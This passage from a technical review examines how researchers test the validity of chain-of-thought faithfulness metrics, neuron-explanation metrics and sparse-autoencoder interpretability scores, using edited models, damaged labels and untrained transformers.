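These results depend on three premises. The first is that the edit worked, which Zaman and Srivastava check with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. If the Berlin copy has learned its new fact, the Berlin explanation should have a lower perplexity than the London one. This was true of nearly all the pairs in FactCheck and of fewer in Multi-hop Reasoning and Object Counting. In Analogy it was true of less than half, perhaps because the new capitals conflict with very well-known facts. Zaman and Srivastava therefore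 call the ICE results for Analogy unreliable, including CC-SHAP's 0.939, the highest figure in the main table.

The perplexity check is weaker than it seems under ICE, because the prompt already contains the new fact and a sentence that repeats it will have lower perplexity. The lower perplexity shows that the model has processed the fact, but not that it uses the fact to answer.

The share of pairs in which the faithful explanation has the lower perplexity is the diagnosticity of perplexity used as a faithfulness metric. On FactCheck, this share is close to 1, higher than the diagnosticity of any metric in the main table. Perplexity would therefore score highest on that task, although it measures how expected a sentence is and doesn't consider how the model reached its answer.

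Changing the weights avoids the problem of having the fact in the prompt. The next table compares results for Filler Tokens with Qwen. Its last row is for the third premise.

| Where the new fact is, and who wrote the explanation | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt (ICE), researchers | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| In the weights (MEMIT), researchers | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | Not tested |
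| In the prompt (ICE), the model | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |

Zaman and Srivastava find no significant difference between the two editing methods outside FactCheck and conclude that the choice has little effect overall. But a difference can be large without being significant, and the results in the table cast some doubt on that conclusion. The drop on FactCheck can be explained by MEMIT's edits, which succeeded far less often there according to the perplexity check. On Object Counting, MEMIT's edits worked better than ICE's, but Filler Tokens still fell to chance.

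### Whether the edit changed the reasoning

The second premise is that the two copies reach the same answer in different ways. FactCheck provides some evidence for this, because an unedited model would say that Rihanna is a singer and the edited copies should say that she isn't. In the other three tasks, the correct answer is the same with or without the edit, so a model that ignored the new fact would still answer correctly. This probably happens in Analogy, where the models are among their most accurate even though the edits mostly fail the perplexity check.

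One published example suggests that the edit may be too weak even in FactCheck. The prompt contains the new fact that the baseball player Satchel Paige plays hurling, and the question is whether he plays baseball. With the full explanation, which ends in "not baseball", the model gives "No" a probability of 0.96. When Early Answering cuts the explanation off in the middle of its third word, the probability falls to 0.05, so the model almost certainly answers "Yes" even though the new fact is still in the prompt. The answer "No" seems to come from the explanation, which states the conclusion outright, rather than from the edit. However, this is a single case, and the broken-off sentence may also have confused the model.

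A more general problem is that Filler Tokens can favor an explanation in this test just because it makes the model more confident in its answer. When a single set of three dots replaces the whole explanation, the resulting text is the same for both explanations in a pair. If the model also chooses the same answer both times, p′ is identical and cancels out of the comparison. In the Berlin example, 0.95 − 0.60 is larger than 0.80 − 0.60 only because 0.95 is larger than 0.80.

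The published results fit this account. If p′ cancels out, the choice of filler can't affect the score. Zaman and Srivastava tried five fillers, including stars and dollar signs, and with Qwen the single-filler version scored 0.948 on FactCheck and 0.786 on Analogy for all five. The original version, which replaces every character with three dots, scored lower on the same tasks, at 0.828 and 0.561.

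A model should be more confident after reading an explanation that agrees with its prompt than after one that contradicts it, so the preference is reasonable here. But a persuasive explanation can also raise a model's confidence, whether or not it reflects how the model would have reached the answer. The test contains no persuasive but unfaithful explanations, so it can't show whether Filler Tokens would reject them.

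It is debatable whether the London explanation is unfaithful to the Berlin copy. If that copy answers "No" because its own chain of thought contains "London is the capital of France", the text does drive the answer. Filler Tokens and Early Answering measure that influence, so a high score would be right, even though the explanation is labelled unfaithful because of the edit. A post-hoc explanation avoids this ambiguity because the model has already answered when it gives one.

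A metric can also be consistently wrong. On Object Counting, Paraphrasing scores 0.117 with the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.137 with the largest, so it ranks the wrong explanation higher nearly nine times out of ten. Its formula may be responsible, since a higher p lowers the Paraphrasing score and raises the Filler Tokens score. A sign error could also be the cause. In a published example, confidence falls from 0.59 to 0.36, which gives 1 − 0.23 = 0.77 by the formula, but the paper reports −0.77. If the calculations contain the same error, Paraphrasing's results are reversed. The public code could settle this.

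### Whether the model could have given the explanation

The third premise is that the constructed explanations resemble those the model would generate. Zaman and Srivastava wrote most of them from templates and used GPT-4o for Multi-hop Reasoning, checking the results by hand. They accept that this makes the explanations less realistic but argue it is necessary because a model's own explanation might not mention the edited fact.

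They tested the premise by letting Qwen write its own explanations of up to 100 tokens (words or parts of words). Filler Tokens then scored between 0.485 and 0.528 (last row of the table above). It won only 7 of 16 comparisons with the other chain-of-thought metrics, while Paraphrasing won 14. They report that the differences between constructed explanations and Qwen's own are not statistically significant, and call constructed explanations a strong alternative. But the ranking of the metrics changed completely, so the finding that Filler Tokens is best applies only to constructed explanations.

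It is hard to say which result to trust. The model's own explanations often failed to reflect the edits in Analogy and Object Counting, so both explanations in a pair could be equally faithful, in which case even a perfect metric would score about 0.5. The constructed explanations have more reliable labels, but most are a sentence long and state the edited fact directly. Real chains of thought are often much longer, and the relevant step may be one among dozens.

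The method also works only with metrics that can score an explanation supplied from outside. This rules out Counterfactual Edits, which changes the input, has the model generate a new explanation, and checks whether that explanation mentions the change. The first version of the study included this metric and reported a diagnosticity of 0.000 for it in every main test. The published version omits it as unsuitable.

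### Other sources of known answers

Several later studies test metrics on reasoning that models produced themselves. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares metrics' verdicts with labels that mark each piece of reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. It measures agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The table shows each metric's average κ over four models on logic questions, next to the number of comparisons it won in the main test with edited models.

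| Metric | Wins with edited models (out of 32) | Average κ with labelled reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 18 | −0.03 |
| Adding Mistakes | 13 | 0.17 |
| Paraphrasing | 8 | 0.11 |

Early Answering drops from first to last, and even the best of the three agrees only weakly with the labels. Perplexity, which would rank first on FactCheck, has κ values of −0.10 and −0.07 on the two models for which the benchmark reports it. The benchmark doesn't include Filler Tokens on these questions, and its versions of the other metrics may differ in detail. Still, a metric's success on edited models doesn't guarantee success on natural reasoning.

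Human labels have problems too. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests metrics against human labels and reports that the metrics fail to detect unfaithful reasoning on questions the models get wrong. Before running the tests, its researchers found that the benchmark's documentation and data disagreed about what the four label codes meant, and they worked out the right reading by reproducing the benchmark's published accuracy figures.

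*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tests its new metrics on two models, one of which reasons more faithfully according to an outside criterion. All of the metrics distinguished the two models significantly, but one rated the less faithful model as more faithful. That metric would have passed a test that checked only for a significant difference.

Researchers can also measure faithfulness directly by editing a model. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) made a model unlearn individual steps of its own reasoning. The chains of thought it wrote afterwards supported different answers, which suggests that changing the weights can affect the reasoning as well as the final answer. ICE can't provide such evidence because it doesn't change the weights.

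## Damaged labels as a test of neuron-explanation metrics

Researchers also write short descriptions of which inputs activate a single part of a network. These descriptions are often only partly right, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds only to dogs, or "poodles" for one that responds to every dog. To test whether metrics score such descriptions lower than the correct one, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, damage the labels that record where a concept occurs.

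### Scoring a description of one unit

A neuron produces a number, its activation, for each input. A neuron explanation is a short text, such as "dogs", that describes which inputs make this number high. Explanations can also describe other units, such as a weighted combination of neurons or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that splits a layer's activations into many features, each active on few inputs.

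Oikarinen and colleagues write the metrics from 19 earlier studies in a common form, s(a, c). The metric s compares a, the unit's activations on a set of inputs, with c, labels that give the probability that the concept is present in each input. The studies differ in where the labels come from, which inputs they use, and whether they label whole images, pixels or words.

This form shows what some familiar procedures measure. Many studies show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. This measures recall, the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept. Another procedure has a language model use the description to predict the activation at each word of a text. These predictions serve as the labels and are correlated with the real activations.

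Precision is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the unit. Some papers swap the names of recall and precision because they treat the unit as a detector of the concept, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues use the concept to predict the unit's activation.

### Removing half the labels or doubling them

Both tests start from the correct concept's labels, which are all 0 or 1, and leave the activations alone.

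- The missing labels test changes each 1 to 0 with probability 0.5. The damaged labels imitate a description that is too narrow.
- The extra labels test keeps every 1 and changes each 0 to 1 with probability m/(n − m), where m is the number of 1s among n inputs. This doubles the number of 1s on average and imitates a description that is too broad.

A sound metric should give the damaged labels a lower score than the correct ones in both tests.

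Suppose a unit is active on the four dog photographs in a set of ten, images 1 to 4, and the correct labels match exactly. The missing labels test might leave labels only on images 1 and 2. The extra labels test labels each of the six images without dogs with probability 4/6, so it might add labels to images 5 to 8.

| Metric | Correct labels (1–4) | Missing labels (1–2) | Extra labels (1–8) |
|---|---|---|---|
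| Recall | 4/4 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Precision | 4/4 = 1 | 2/2 = 1 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| IoU (intersection over union) | 4/4 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 10/10 = 1 | 8/10 = 0.8 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

IoU is the number of inputs that both activate the unit and have the label, divided by the number that do either. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the unit and the label agree.

Recall gives the doubled labels a perfect score because every active image still has its label. It would score "animals" as highly as "dogs" for this unit, as would people who see only its most activating images. Precision has the opposite fault and gives the halved labels a perfect score.

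Overly broad descriptions are common in practice. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found 101 language-model features in one set of annotations that shared the description "plural nouns". A metric that ignores extra labels could rate that description highly for all of them.

### Results for 18 metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted the units for which its score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if its score fell by that much for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units and on simulated units whose activations match the labels perfectly.

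The real units, about 5,500 in total, came from eight settings:

- The output neurons of an image classifier, ViT-B-16, trained on ImageNet, including 400 units for broader categories.
- 2,048 hidden neurons of a ResNet-50, also trained on ImageNet.
- The output neurons and 512 hidden neurons of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes.
- Two sets of 112 units trained to detect features of birds, such as wing colour.
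- The output neurons for the 500 most common tokens in two language models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL.

For output neurons, the correct concept is the class or token that the neuron predicts. Hidden neurons have no such label, so the researchers used the dataset label with the highest IoU.

The table shows the share of real units whose score fell. Top-and-random sampling uses 25 highly activating inputs and 25 random ones.

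| Metric | What it measures | Missing labels | Extra labels | Failed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Linear agreement between activations and labels | 99.4% | 99.9% | None |
| Cosine similarity | Angle between the two lists | 99.5% | 99.3% | None |
| AUPRC | Precision averaged over levels of recall | 95.6% | 99.5% | None |
| F1-score | Harmonic mean of recall and precision | 93.7% | 99.8% | None |
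| IoU | Overlap of active and labelled inputs | 93.6% | 99.8% | None |
| Precision | Share of labelled inputs that are active | 45.7% | 99.8% | Missing |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | Mean of precision and the share of unlabelled inputs that are inactive | 64.2% | 99.5% | Missing |
| Inverse AUC | Chance that a labelled input activates the unit more than an unlabelled one | 52.8% | 100.0% | Missing |
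| Mean activation difference (MAD) | Mean activation on labelled inputs minus the mean on the rest | 59.8% | 99.3% | Missing |
| Recall | Share of active inputs that have the label | 98.7% | 0.0% | Extra |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of recall and the share of inactive inputs without the label | 98.7% | 53.7% | Extra |
| AUC | Chance that an active input has a higher label than an inactive one | 95.0% | 59.2% | Extra |
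| Correlation, top-and-random | Correlation on the 50 sampled inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Extra, and narrowly missing |
| Accuracy | Share of inputs on which unit and label agree | 23.8% | 70.4% | Both |
| Spearman correlation | Correlation of ranks | 64.1% | 49.2% | Both |
| Spearman, top-and-random | Rank correlation on the 50 sampled inputs | 80.0% | 59.8% | Both |
| WPMI | Labels on active inputs, with a penalty for common concepts | 95.9% | 58.8% | Unclear |
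| Inverse AUPRC | AUPRC with activations predicting labels | 99.2% | 95.6% | Unclear |

WPMI passes with some settings and fails with others. Inverse AUPRC fails only in simulation, when the concept occurs in half the inputs.

A figure near 50% usually means that the metric doesn't respond to the damage. Deleting half the labels at random leaves precision the same on average, so it rises for some units and falls for others. Recall instead gets 0% in the extra labels test because new labels can never lower recall.

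F1-score and IoU pass on average but not in every setting. In the missing labels test, their scores fell for only 57% of the scene classifier's output neurons, while AUPRC scores fell for 84%. Correlation and cosine similarity scores fell for at least 97% of units in all eight settings.

Selbæk and Hammer added noise to attributions in graded steps, whereas these tests use one fixed amount of damage. Oikarinen and colleagues did repeat the tests on the ViT-B-16 output neurons, keeping a third or three quarters of the labels, or using 1.33 or 3 times as many, and largely the same metrics failed.

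They also replaced the random damage with real categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, and describe the results as essentially identical. The same metrics passed, but some failing metrics did much better with the real categories. In the extra labels test, balanced accuracy fell for 0% of units when the added labels were random and for 65% when they came from real broader categories. The random version may therefore exaggerate how badly some metrics handle realistic mistakes.

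### Why rare concepts cause failures

Many failures come from concepts that occur in few inputs. If the four dogs are among 10,000 photographs instead of ten, IoU still falls from 1 to 0.5 in both tests, but accuracy falls only to 0.9998 with missing labels and 0.9996 with extra ones, because the unit and the labels agree on nearly all the photographs without dogs.

Oikarinen and colleagues derive exactly how much the scores fall for a simulated unit that matches its concept perfectly. If the concept occurs in a share γ of the inputs, extra labels lower accuracy by γ and balanced accuracy by γ/(2(1 − γ)). Both decreases approach 0 as the concept gets rarer. F1-score falls by 1/3 and IoU by 1/2, regardless of γ.

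The real units fit this pattern. Each ImageNet class covers 0.1% of the images, while the bird features all occur in at least 5%. In the extra labels test, balanced accuracy fell for only 24% of the ViT-B-16 output neurons but for all of the bird units.

A metric whose score falls by a tiny amount is better than one whose score doesn't fall at all. With a threshold of 0.0001 instead of 0.001, accuracy responds to extra labels for 99.9% of the ViT-B-16 output neurons, while recall still responds for none. A tiny drop would be enough to choose between two descriptions of the same unit if the labels were exact, but labels from people contain mistakes.

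A follow-up, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), measured an error rate of about 13% among paid raters. For a concept present in one image out of 1,000, that would yield about 130 false labels for each true one. The study therefore combines several people's ratings with a model's estimate of how likely the concept is. It mostly shows raters the images likely to affect the score, then gives each image less weight the more it was oversampled. These steps cut the estimated cost of scoring 1,000 descriptions by correlation from $108,000 to $720.

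Top-and-random sampling similarly oversamples the active inputs but doesn't correct for it. If the concept occurs in 0.1% of inputs, the extra labels also land on about 0.1% of the others. The score can change only if the 25 random inputs include one with an extra label, which happens only about 2.5% of the time. In simulation, the score fell in 2.7% of cases. For a concept in 1% of inputs, the calculation gives 22%, and the simulation gave 22.6%. Correlation computed on the sample therefore behaves much like recall, although correlation computed on all inputs passes both tests.

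The way researchers build a test set can also reveal the correct answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined stored test sets for fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether the marked words in a text fit a description. A rule that ignored the description and used only traces of how the set was built beat the stored language-model scorers on every set.

Rare concepts also make some scores hard to estimate. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) derives how far a score measured on a sample can be from its true value. For 10,000 inputs and a concept that occurs in 0.1% of them, the paper's formulas give a 95% margin of 0.014 for accuracy and 0.43 for inverse AUC. Accuracy was also the quickest to settle in the paper's simulations, so its estimates are the most stable even though it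 fails both label tests.

### Adding a constant to the activations

Cosine similarity passes both label tests, but adding a constant to every activation can make a wrong description score higher than the correct one. In the example with ten photographs, suppose the unit's activation is 1 on the dogs and 0 on the other images. Cosine similarity is 1 for the correct labels and 0.71 for the eight labels of the extra labels test. If we add 1 to every activation, so that the unit gives 2 for dogs and 1 for everything else, the correct labels score 0.85 and the overly broad ones 0.90.

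This happens because cosine similarity measures the angle from zero. When every activation is well above zero, the list of activations is closer in angle to a list in which every label is 1. Correlation subtracts each list's average before comparing them, so it stays at 1 for the correct labels and 0.41 for the broad ones.

Adding a constant to a unit's activations doesn't change what the network can compute, because the next layer can cancel it with its own constant. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to the activations of the bird-feature units in one model and scored how well each metric then picked out the correct concepts, from 0 to 1. In their table, the score for cosine similarity dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, and the scores for the other metrics did not change. Their text gives different figures for cosine similarity, 99.07% and 0.93%, but the drop is similarly large. They recommend using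 correlation instead of cosine similarity.

### Units with known concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics without damaging any labels. They took units whose concept they knew, such as the output neuron for a class, and used each metric to score every pairing of a unit with a concept. With 1,000 units and 1,000 concepts, 1,000 of the million pairs are correct. A good metric should score the correct pairs above the others. They measured this with the AUPRC of each metric's scores, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.

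The table shows the average over all ten settings and two individual settings, both for ViT-B-16 with ImageNet's own labels. One uses only the 1,000 classes, and the other adds the 400 broader categories.

| Metric | 1,000 classes | With broader categories | Average of ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.841 |
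| F1-score and IoU | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.814 |
| Precision | 0.999 | 0.859 | 0.804 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.942 | 0.812 | 0.757 |
| MAD | 0.999 | 0.187 | 0.695 |
| Recall | 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.672 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.085 |

The metrics that passed the label tests rank highest, but precision, which failed one of the tests, is only 0.010 behind F1-score on average. The comparison also relies on output neurons and other units trained to match a concept. Hidden neurons may behave differently, and Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying too strongly on these results.

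In the two ImageNet settings, recall's result depends heavily on which wrong concepts are included. It is almost perfect (0.999) when the wrong concepts are other classes, because a neuron for one breed of dog is rarely active on photographs of another class. Once the concepts include broader categories, "dog" gets the same recall for that neuron as the correct breed, and the result falls to 0.083.

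### The random baseline in CoSy

In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) validated their metrics with random explanations. CoSy uses a text-to-image model to generate 50 pictures from a neuron's description, then compares the neuron's activations on these pictures with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. Its two scores are the inverse AUC from the table of 18 metrics and a version of MAD that divides the difference by the spread of the control activations.

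The check compared the true class name with a randomly chosen one for 50 output neurons in each of four ImageNet classifiers.

| Classifier | AUC, true label | AUC, random label | MAD, true label | MAD, random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

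The true labels score clearly higher than the random ones, which score about 0.5 on AUC, the value expected by chance. When the researchers repeated the check without the target class, the random labels scored between 0.49 and 0.52.

This baseline helps interpret CoSy's scores for hidden neurons, which have no known label. Descriptions from MILAN, a method that writes free-form text, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65 across six models, so some were no better than random class names. But the baseline can't be used to rank methods with close scores, such as CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which scored 0.95 and 0.96 on one ResNet50, both far above random.

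Passing this check is weaker evidence than passing the label tests, because a random class usually has nothing in common with the correct one. In the example with ten photographs, a wrong description that fits only images 5 to 8 has a recall and precision of 0. Recall and precision would both pass this check easily, although each gives a perfect score to one kind of half-wrong label.

CoSy's scores have the same weakness as precision. Suppose a neuron is active on all dogs, and 1% of the control photographs show dogs. Generated pictures of poodles activate it as strongly as pictures of dogs in general, so "poodles" and "dogs" both get an AUC of about 0.99. "Animals" would score lower, because many of the generated animals would not activate the neuron. In the missing labels test, inverse AUC fell for 53% of units and MAD for 60%, which is not far from chance. Oikarinen and colleagues tested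 MAD without CoSy's division by the spread, but the spread is the same for every description of a neuron, so dividing by it can't change which description scores highest.

Metrics that respond weakly to missing labels suit CoSy because it treats every control photograph as lacking the concept, although some contain it. A metric that responded strongly to missing labels would penalise correct descriptions too. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on real ones, then combining the two into an F1-score. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes a similar split for language-model features, where scores based on generated text penalise broad descriptions and scores based on recognising real examples penalise narrow ones.

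The random check is still necessary, because a metric can pass both label tests while ignoring which inputs have the labels. For example, a metric could count the active inputs and the labelled inputs and divide the smaller count by the larger. On a perfectly matching unit, its score would fall from 1 to 0.5 when half the labels disappear or when their number doubles, so it would pass both tests. But since all ImageNet classes are equally common in the validation images, it would score a random class name as highly as the true one, and CoSy's check would reveal the fault.

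## Interpretability scores on trained and untrained language models

CoSy's check replaces the correct description of a neuron with a random one. A more drastic check keeps the procedure the same but replaces the network with an untrained one, whose weights are random numbers. If a score is meant to show that researchers have found something the network learned, it should drop when the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) ran this check on a popular method for studying language models that combines sparse autoencoders with automated interpretability scores.

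### How a sparse autoencoder works

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, represents each token as a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. A single number in the list usually responds to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept its own direction.

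Suppose the list has only two numbers and the network uses them for three concepts. Sport is (1, 0), money is (0, 1) and France is (−0.7, −0.7). The first number rises for sport and falls for France, so it is ambiguous by itself. But if few concepts are present at once, the two numbers together show which ones. For example, (−1.4, −1.4) is 2 times France.

A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions without labels. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for these autoencoders, give the basic form:

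h = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

Here x is the network's list of numbers for one token, and h is a much longer list in which most entries are 0. Each entry of h is a feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. ReLU replaces negative values with 0. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make this sum small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of h)

The first term trains the autoencoder to reconstruct x accurately, and the second trains it to use few features at a time. The TopK variant drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries of h.

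### Scoring the descriptions

An autoencoder's features come without names, and there can be hundreds of thousands of them. Researchers therefore let language models do the describing and the checking:

1. Collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
3. Give a language model the description and some new texts, and ask which ones activate the feature.
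4. Compare its answers with the real activations.

The automated interpretability score measures how often a language model's answers are right, as an accuracy or an AUC. The model judges whole texts in the detection version and marked tokens within a text in fuzzing. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

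What counts as a low score depends on the metric and the test set. Heap and colleagues use AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. SAEBench uses accuracy on 14 texts per feature, 10 of them random. If none of the random texts activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" scores 10/14, or 0.71.

### Five versions of the same network

Heap and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared five versions of each model. The embedding in the table is the list of numbers the network starts with for each token.

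| Version | Embeddings | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, one fixed list per token | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | New noise each time a token occurs | Trained |

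The re-randomised versions destroy far more of the trained model than MetaQuantus's model perturbation, which multiplies the existing weights by random numbers. Unlike the others, the control keeps the trained layers but removes any stable link between a word and the numbers that represent it, so no description of its features should work.

For each version of the model, Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at several layers, using 100 million tokens of text. The autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active at a time. The researchers then used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to score 100 random features from each autoencoder, mainly by fuzzing.

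On the largest model, the curves for the trained version and the three untrained ones overlap, while the control stays close to chance. On Pythia-70M, however, the untrained versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and the gap was smaller in larger models. An earlier study of single-layer transformers also found that the score separated trained networks from random ones. The paper's title is therefore broader than its evidence, though its abstract says only that the scores are similar "in many settings". The sample of 100 features per autoencoder could also be too small to detect a slight difference.

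The other common metrics gave similar results. Explained variance, the share of the variation in x that the autoencoder reproduces, was often far lower for the control than for the untrained versions, whose values were closer to the trained model's. Another metric measures how well the language model predicts text when the rebuilt list replaces the original. Heap and colleagues note that this metric is meaningful only for the trained model, since an untrained one predicts badly either way.

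### The measure that differed

Heap and colleagues had expected the untrained networks to yield simpler features, and they showed this by measuring token entropy. For each feature, they summed the activation on each distinct token in its strongest examples, then computed the entropy of that distribution. A feature that activates only on the token "papers" has an entropy of 0. If 60% of its activation falls on one token and 20% on each of two others, the entropy is 1.37 bits.

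In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if deeper features respond to ideas that many words can express. In the untrained versions, entropy was usually lower and did not rise this way. Their features mostly respond to one or a few particular tokens.

In the published examples from Pythia-6.9B, one feature of the step-0 version responds to "trainers" in a text about tennis coaches, an advertisement for running shoes and a report on medical simulators. A feature of a re-randomised version responds to "Stark" in the town name Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in "Tony Stark". The language model described the second feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which misses the shared string "Stark".

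The control has high entropy at every layer even though its features are meaningless, so entropy can't replace the interpretability score. The two measures are informative together, though. In the untrained versions, descriptions were usually less accurate for features that responded to more tokens. Only the trained model had features that responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

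### Why an untrained network has describable features

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that text already has a sparse structure, with few of its many possible concepts present at any point, and that random weights preserve it. For a single weight matrix, this follows from algebra. If the input is x = Az + noise, where z is a sparse list of concepts and the columns of A are their directions, then multiplying by any matrix M gives Mx = (MA)z + M × noise. The list z is unchanged, and the concepts' directions are now the columns of MA. In the example with three concepts, doubling the first number moves sport to (2, 0) and France to (−1.4, −0.7), but there are still three directions to find.

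The second hypothesis is that random networks make their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues tested this with artificial data that packed 512 concepts into 256 numbers, with about five present at a time, and with Gaussian noise for comparison. Autoencoders could rebuild the artificial data with much sparser activations than they needed for the noise. After both passed through a small random network, this difference nearly vanished, and the network's output looked fairly sparse for both inputs. Lists of numbers that represent English words also became easier to rebuild sparsely after passing through a random network.

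It remains unclear which effect matters more in the untrained transformers. Sparse-looking numbers are probably not enough to produce describable features, because the control also feeds noise through a network and its scores stay near chance. Unlike the control, the untrained transformers have a fixed list of numbers for each token. Because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, much of that list can survive to the deeper layers, where an autoencoder can find it.

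### SAEBench's comparison

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar check on Pythia-1B. They trained one set of autoencoders on the tenth layer of the finished model and another on the same layer at step 0, with 16,000 features and 100 million tokens each. They then applied five of their metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features can predict a labelled concept, such as the profession described in a text | Trained, clearly |
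| Spurious Correlation Removal | Whether removing a few features rids a classifier of an unwanted cue | Trained, clearly |
| KL divergence score | How much of the damage done by deleting the layer's output the rebuilt version avoids | Trained, clearly |
| Automated interpretability (detection) | Whether descriptions predict activations | Trained, slightly |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation | Whether removing one concept's features affects only that concept | Step 0 |

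Sparse probing and Spurious Correlation Removal, which use labelled concepts, distinguish the trained network from the untrained one much better than the interpretability score does. In Spurious Correlation Removal, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using data in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The experimenters then delete the features most closely tied to gender and measure how much the classifier improves on balanced data.

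Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains a separate classifier for each concept and deletes the features that matter most for one classifier. If deleting the "dentist" features lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 0.20 and the other classifiers' accuracy by 0.02 on average, the score is the difference, 0.18.

Karvonen and colleagues warn against taking the higher TPP score on the step-0 model as evidence that the metric is bad. They designed their metrics to compare autoencoders trained on the same model, and differences in score between models reflect the abilities of the networks as well as the quality of the autoencoders. In the sparse probing tests, a classifier that read the residual stream directly reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The same warning applies to the results that favour the trained model, whose scores may be higher partly because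 the network holds more information for any autoencoder to find.

The random network's lower starting accuracy doesn't explain the TPP result. If guessing is right half the time, its classifier can fall at most 34 points from 84%, while the trained model's can fall 44 points from 94%, which should favour the trained model. The random network's information about dentists may lie mostly in a few tokens, such as "dentist" and "teeth", so that deleting a few features removes it cleanly. A trained network may spread the concept over many features. If so, the random network's features really are better separated, and the metric is correct.

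Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that their use of detection instead of fuzzing may partly explain why they found a gap in interpretability scores.

### Whether the high score is a mistake

Heap and colleagues raise the possibility that a random network contains simple features inherited from the text, since an untrained network still transforms its input and an autoencoder may describe that transformation faithfully. If the network has a separate direction for "papers", then a feature for "papers" exists, and an accurate description of it deserves a high score. A contributor to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* was also unsurprised that autoencoders learn features of the data instead of the model, but added that the scoring procedure partly explains the result. The 84% accuracy on the random Pythia model supports the possibility of inherited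 features, since it shows that the untrained residual stream carries a lot of information about the text.

The alternative is that the metric gives high scores to any description. Swapping the descriptions among the features of the same untrained network could test this. If the scores stay high, they don't depend on which description a feature gets. If they fall to about 0.5, the original descriptions captured something about their features. The label tests for neuron explanations use the same logic.

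There is already evidence that the score can vary. It falls to near chance on the control, and it fell sharply in the deeper layers of Pythia-1B when Heap and colleagues trained the autoencoders on only a million tokens. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a score of 0.866 for the neurons of a network built so that few of them are active at once. Ordinary networks, including one of the same width, scored between 0.565 and 0.667, where chance was 0.5.

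The score therefore seems to depend on whether a feature has a consistent pattern, but not on whether the network learned that pattern. A high score is good evidence that a description fits a feature, but poor evidence that the feature reflects what the network learned in training.

Testing the second claim requires a harder comparison. One could replace each description with a list of the tokens that activate the feature most, and score the list. If the list scores as well as the description, the feature depends only on which word appears. One could also choose test texts in which the same word has different meanings. A feature that responds to "trainers" only when the word refers to people must use the context, whereas the step-0 feature doesn't.

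### A concept search that needs a trained model

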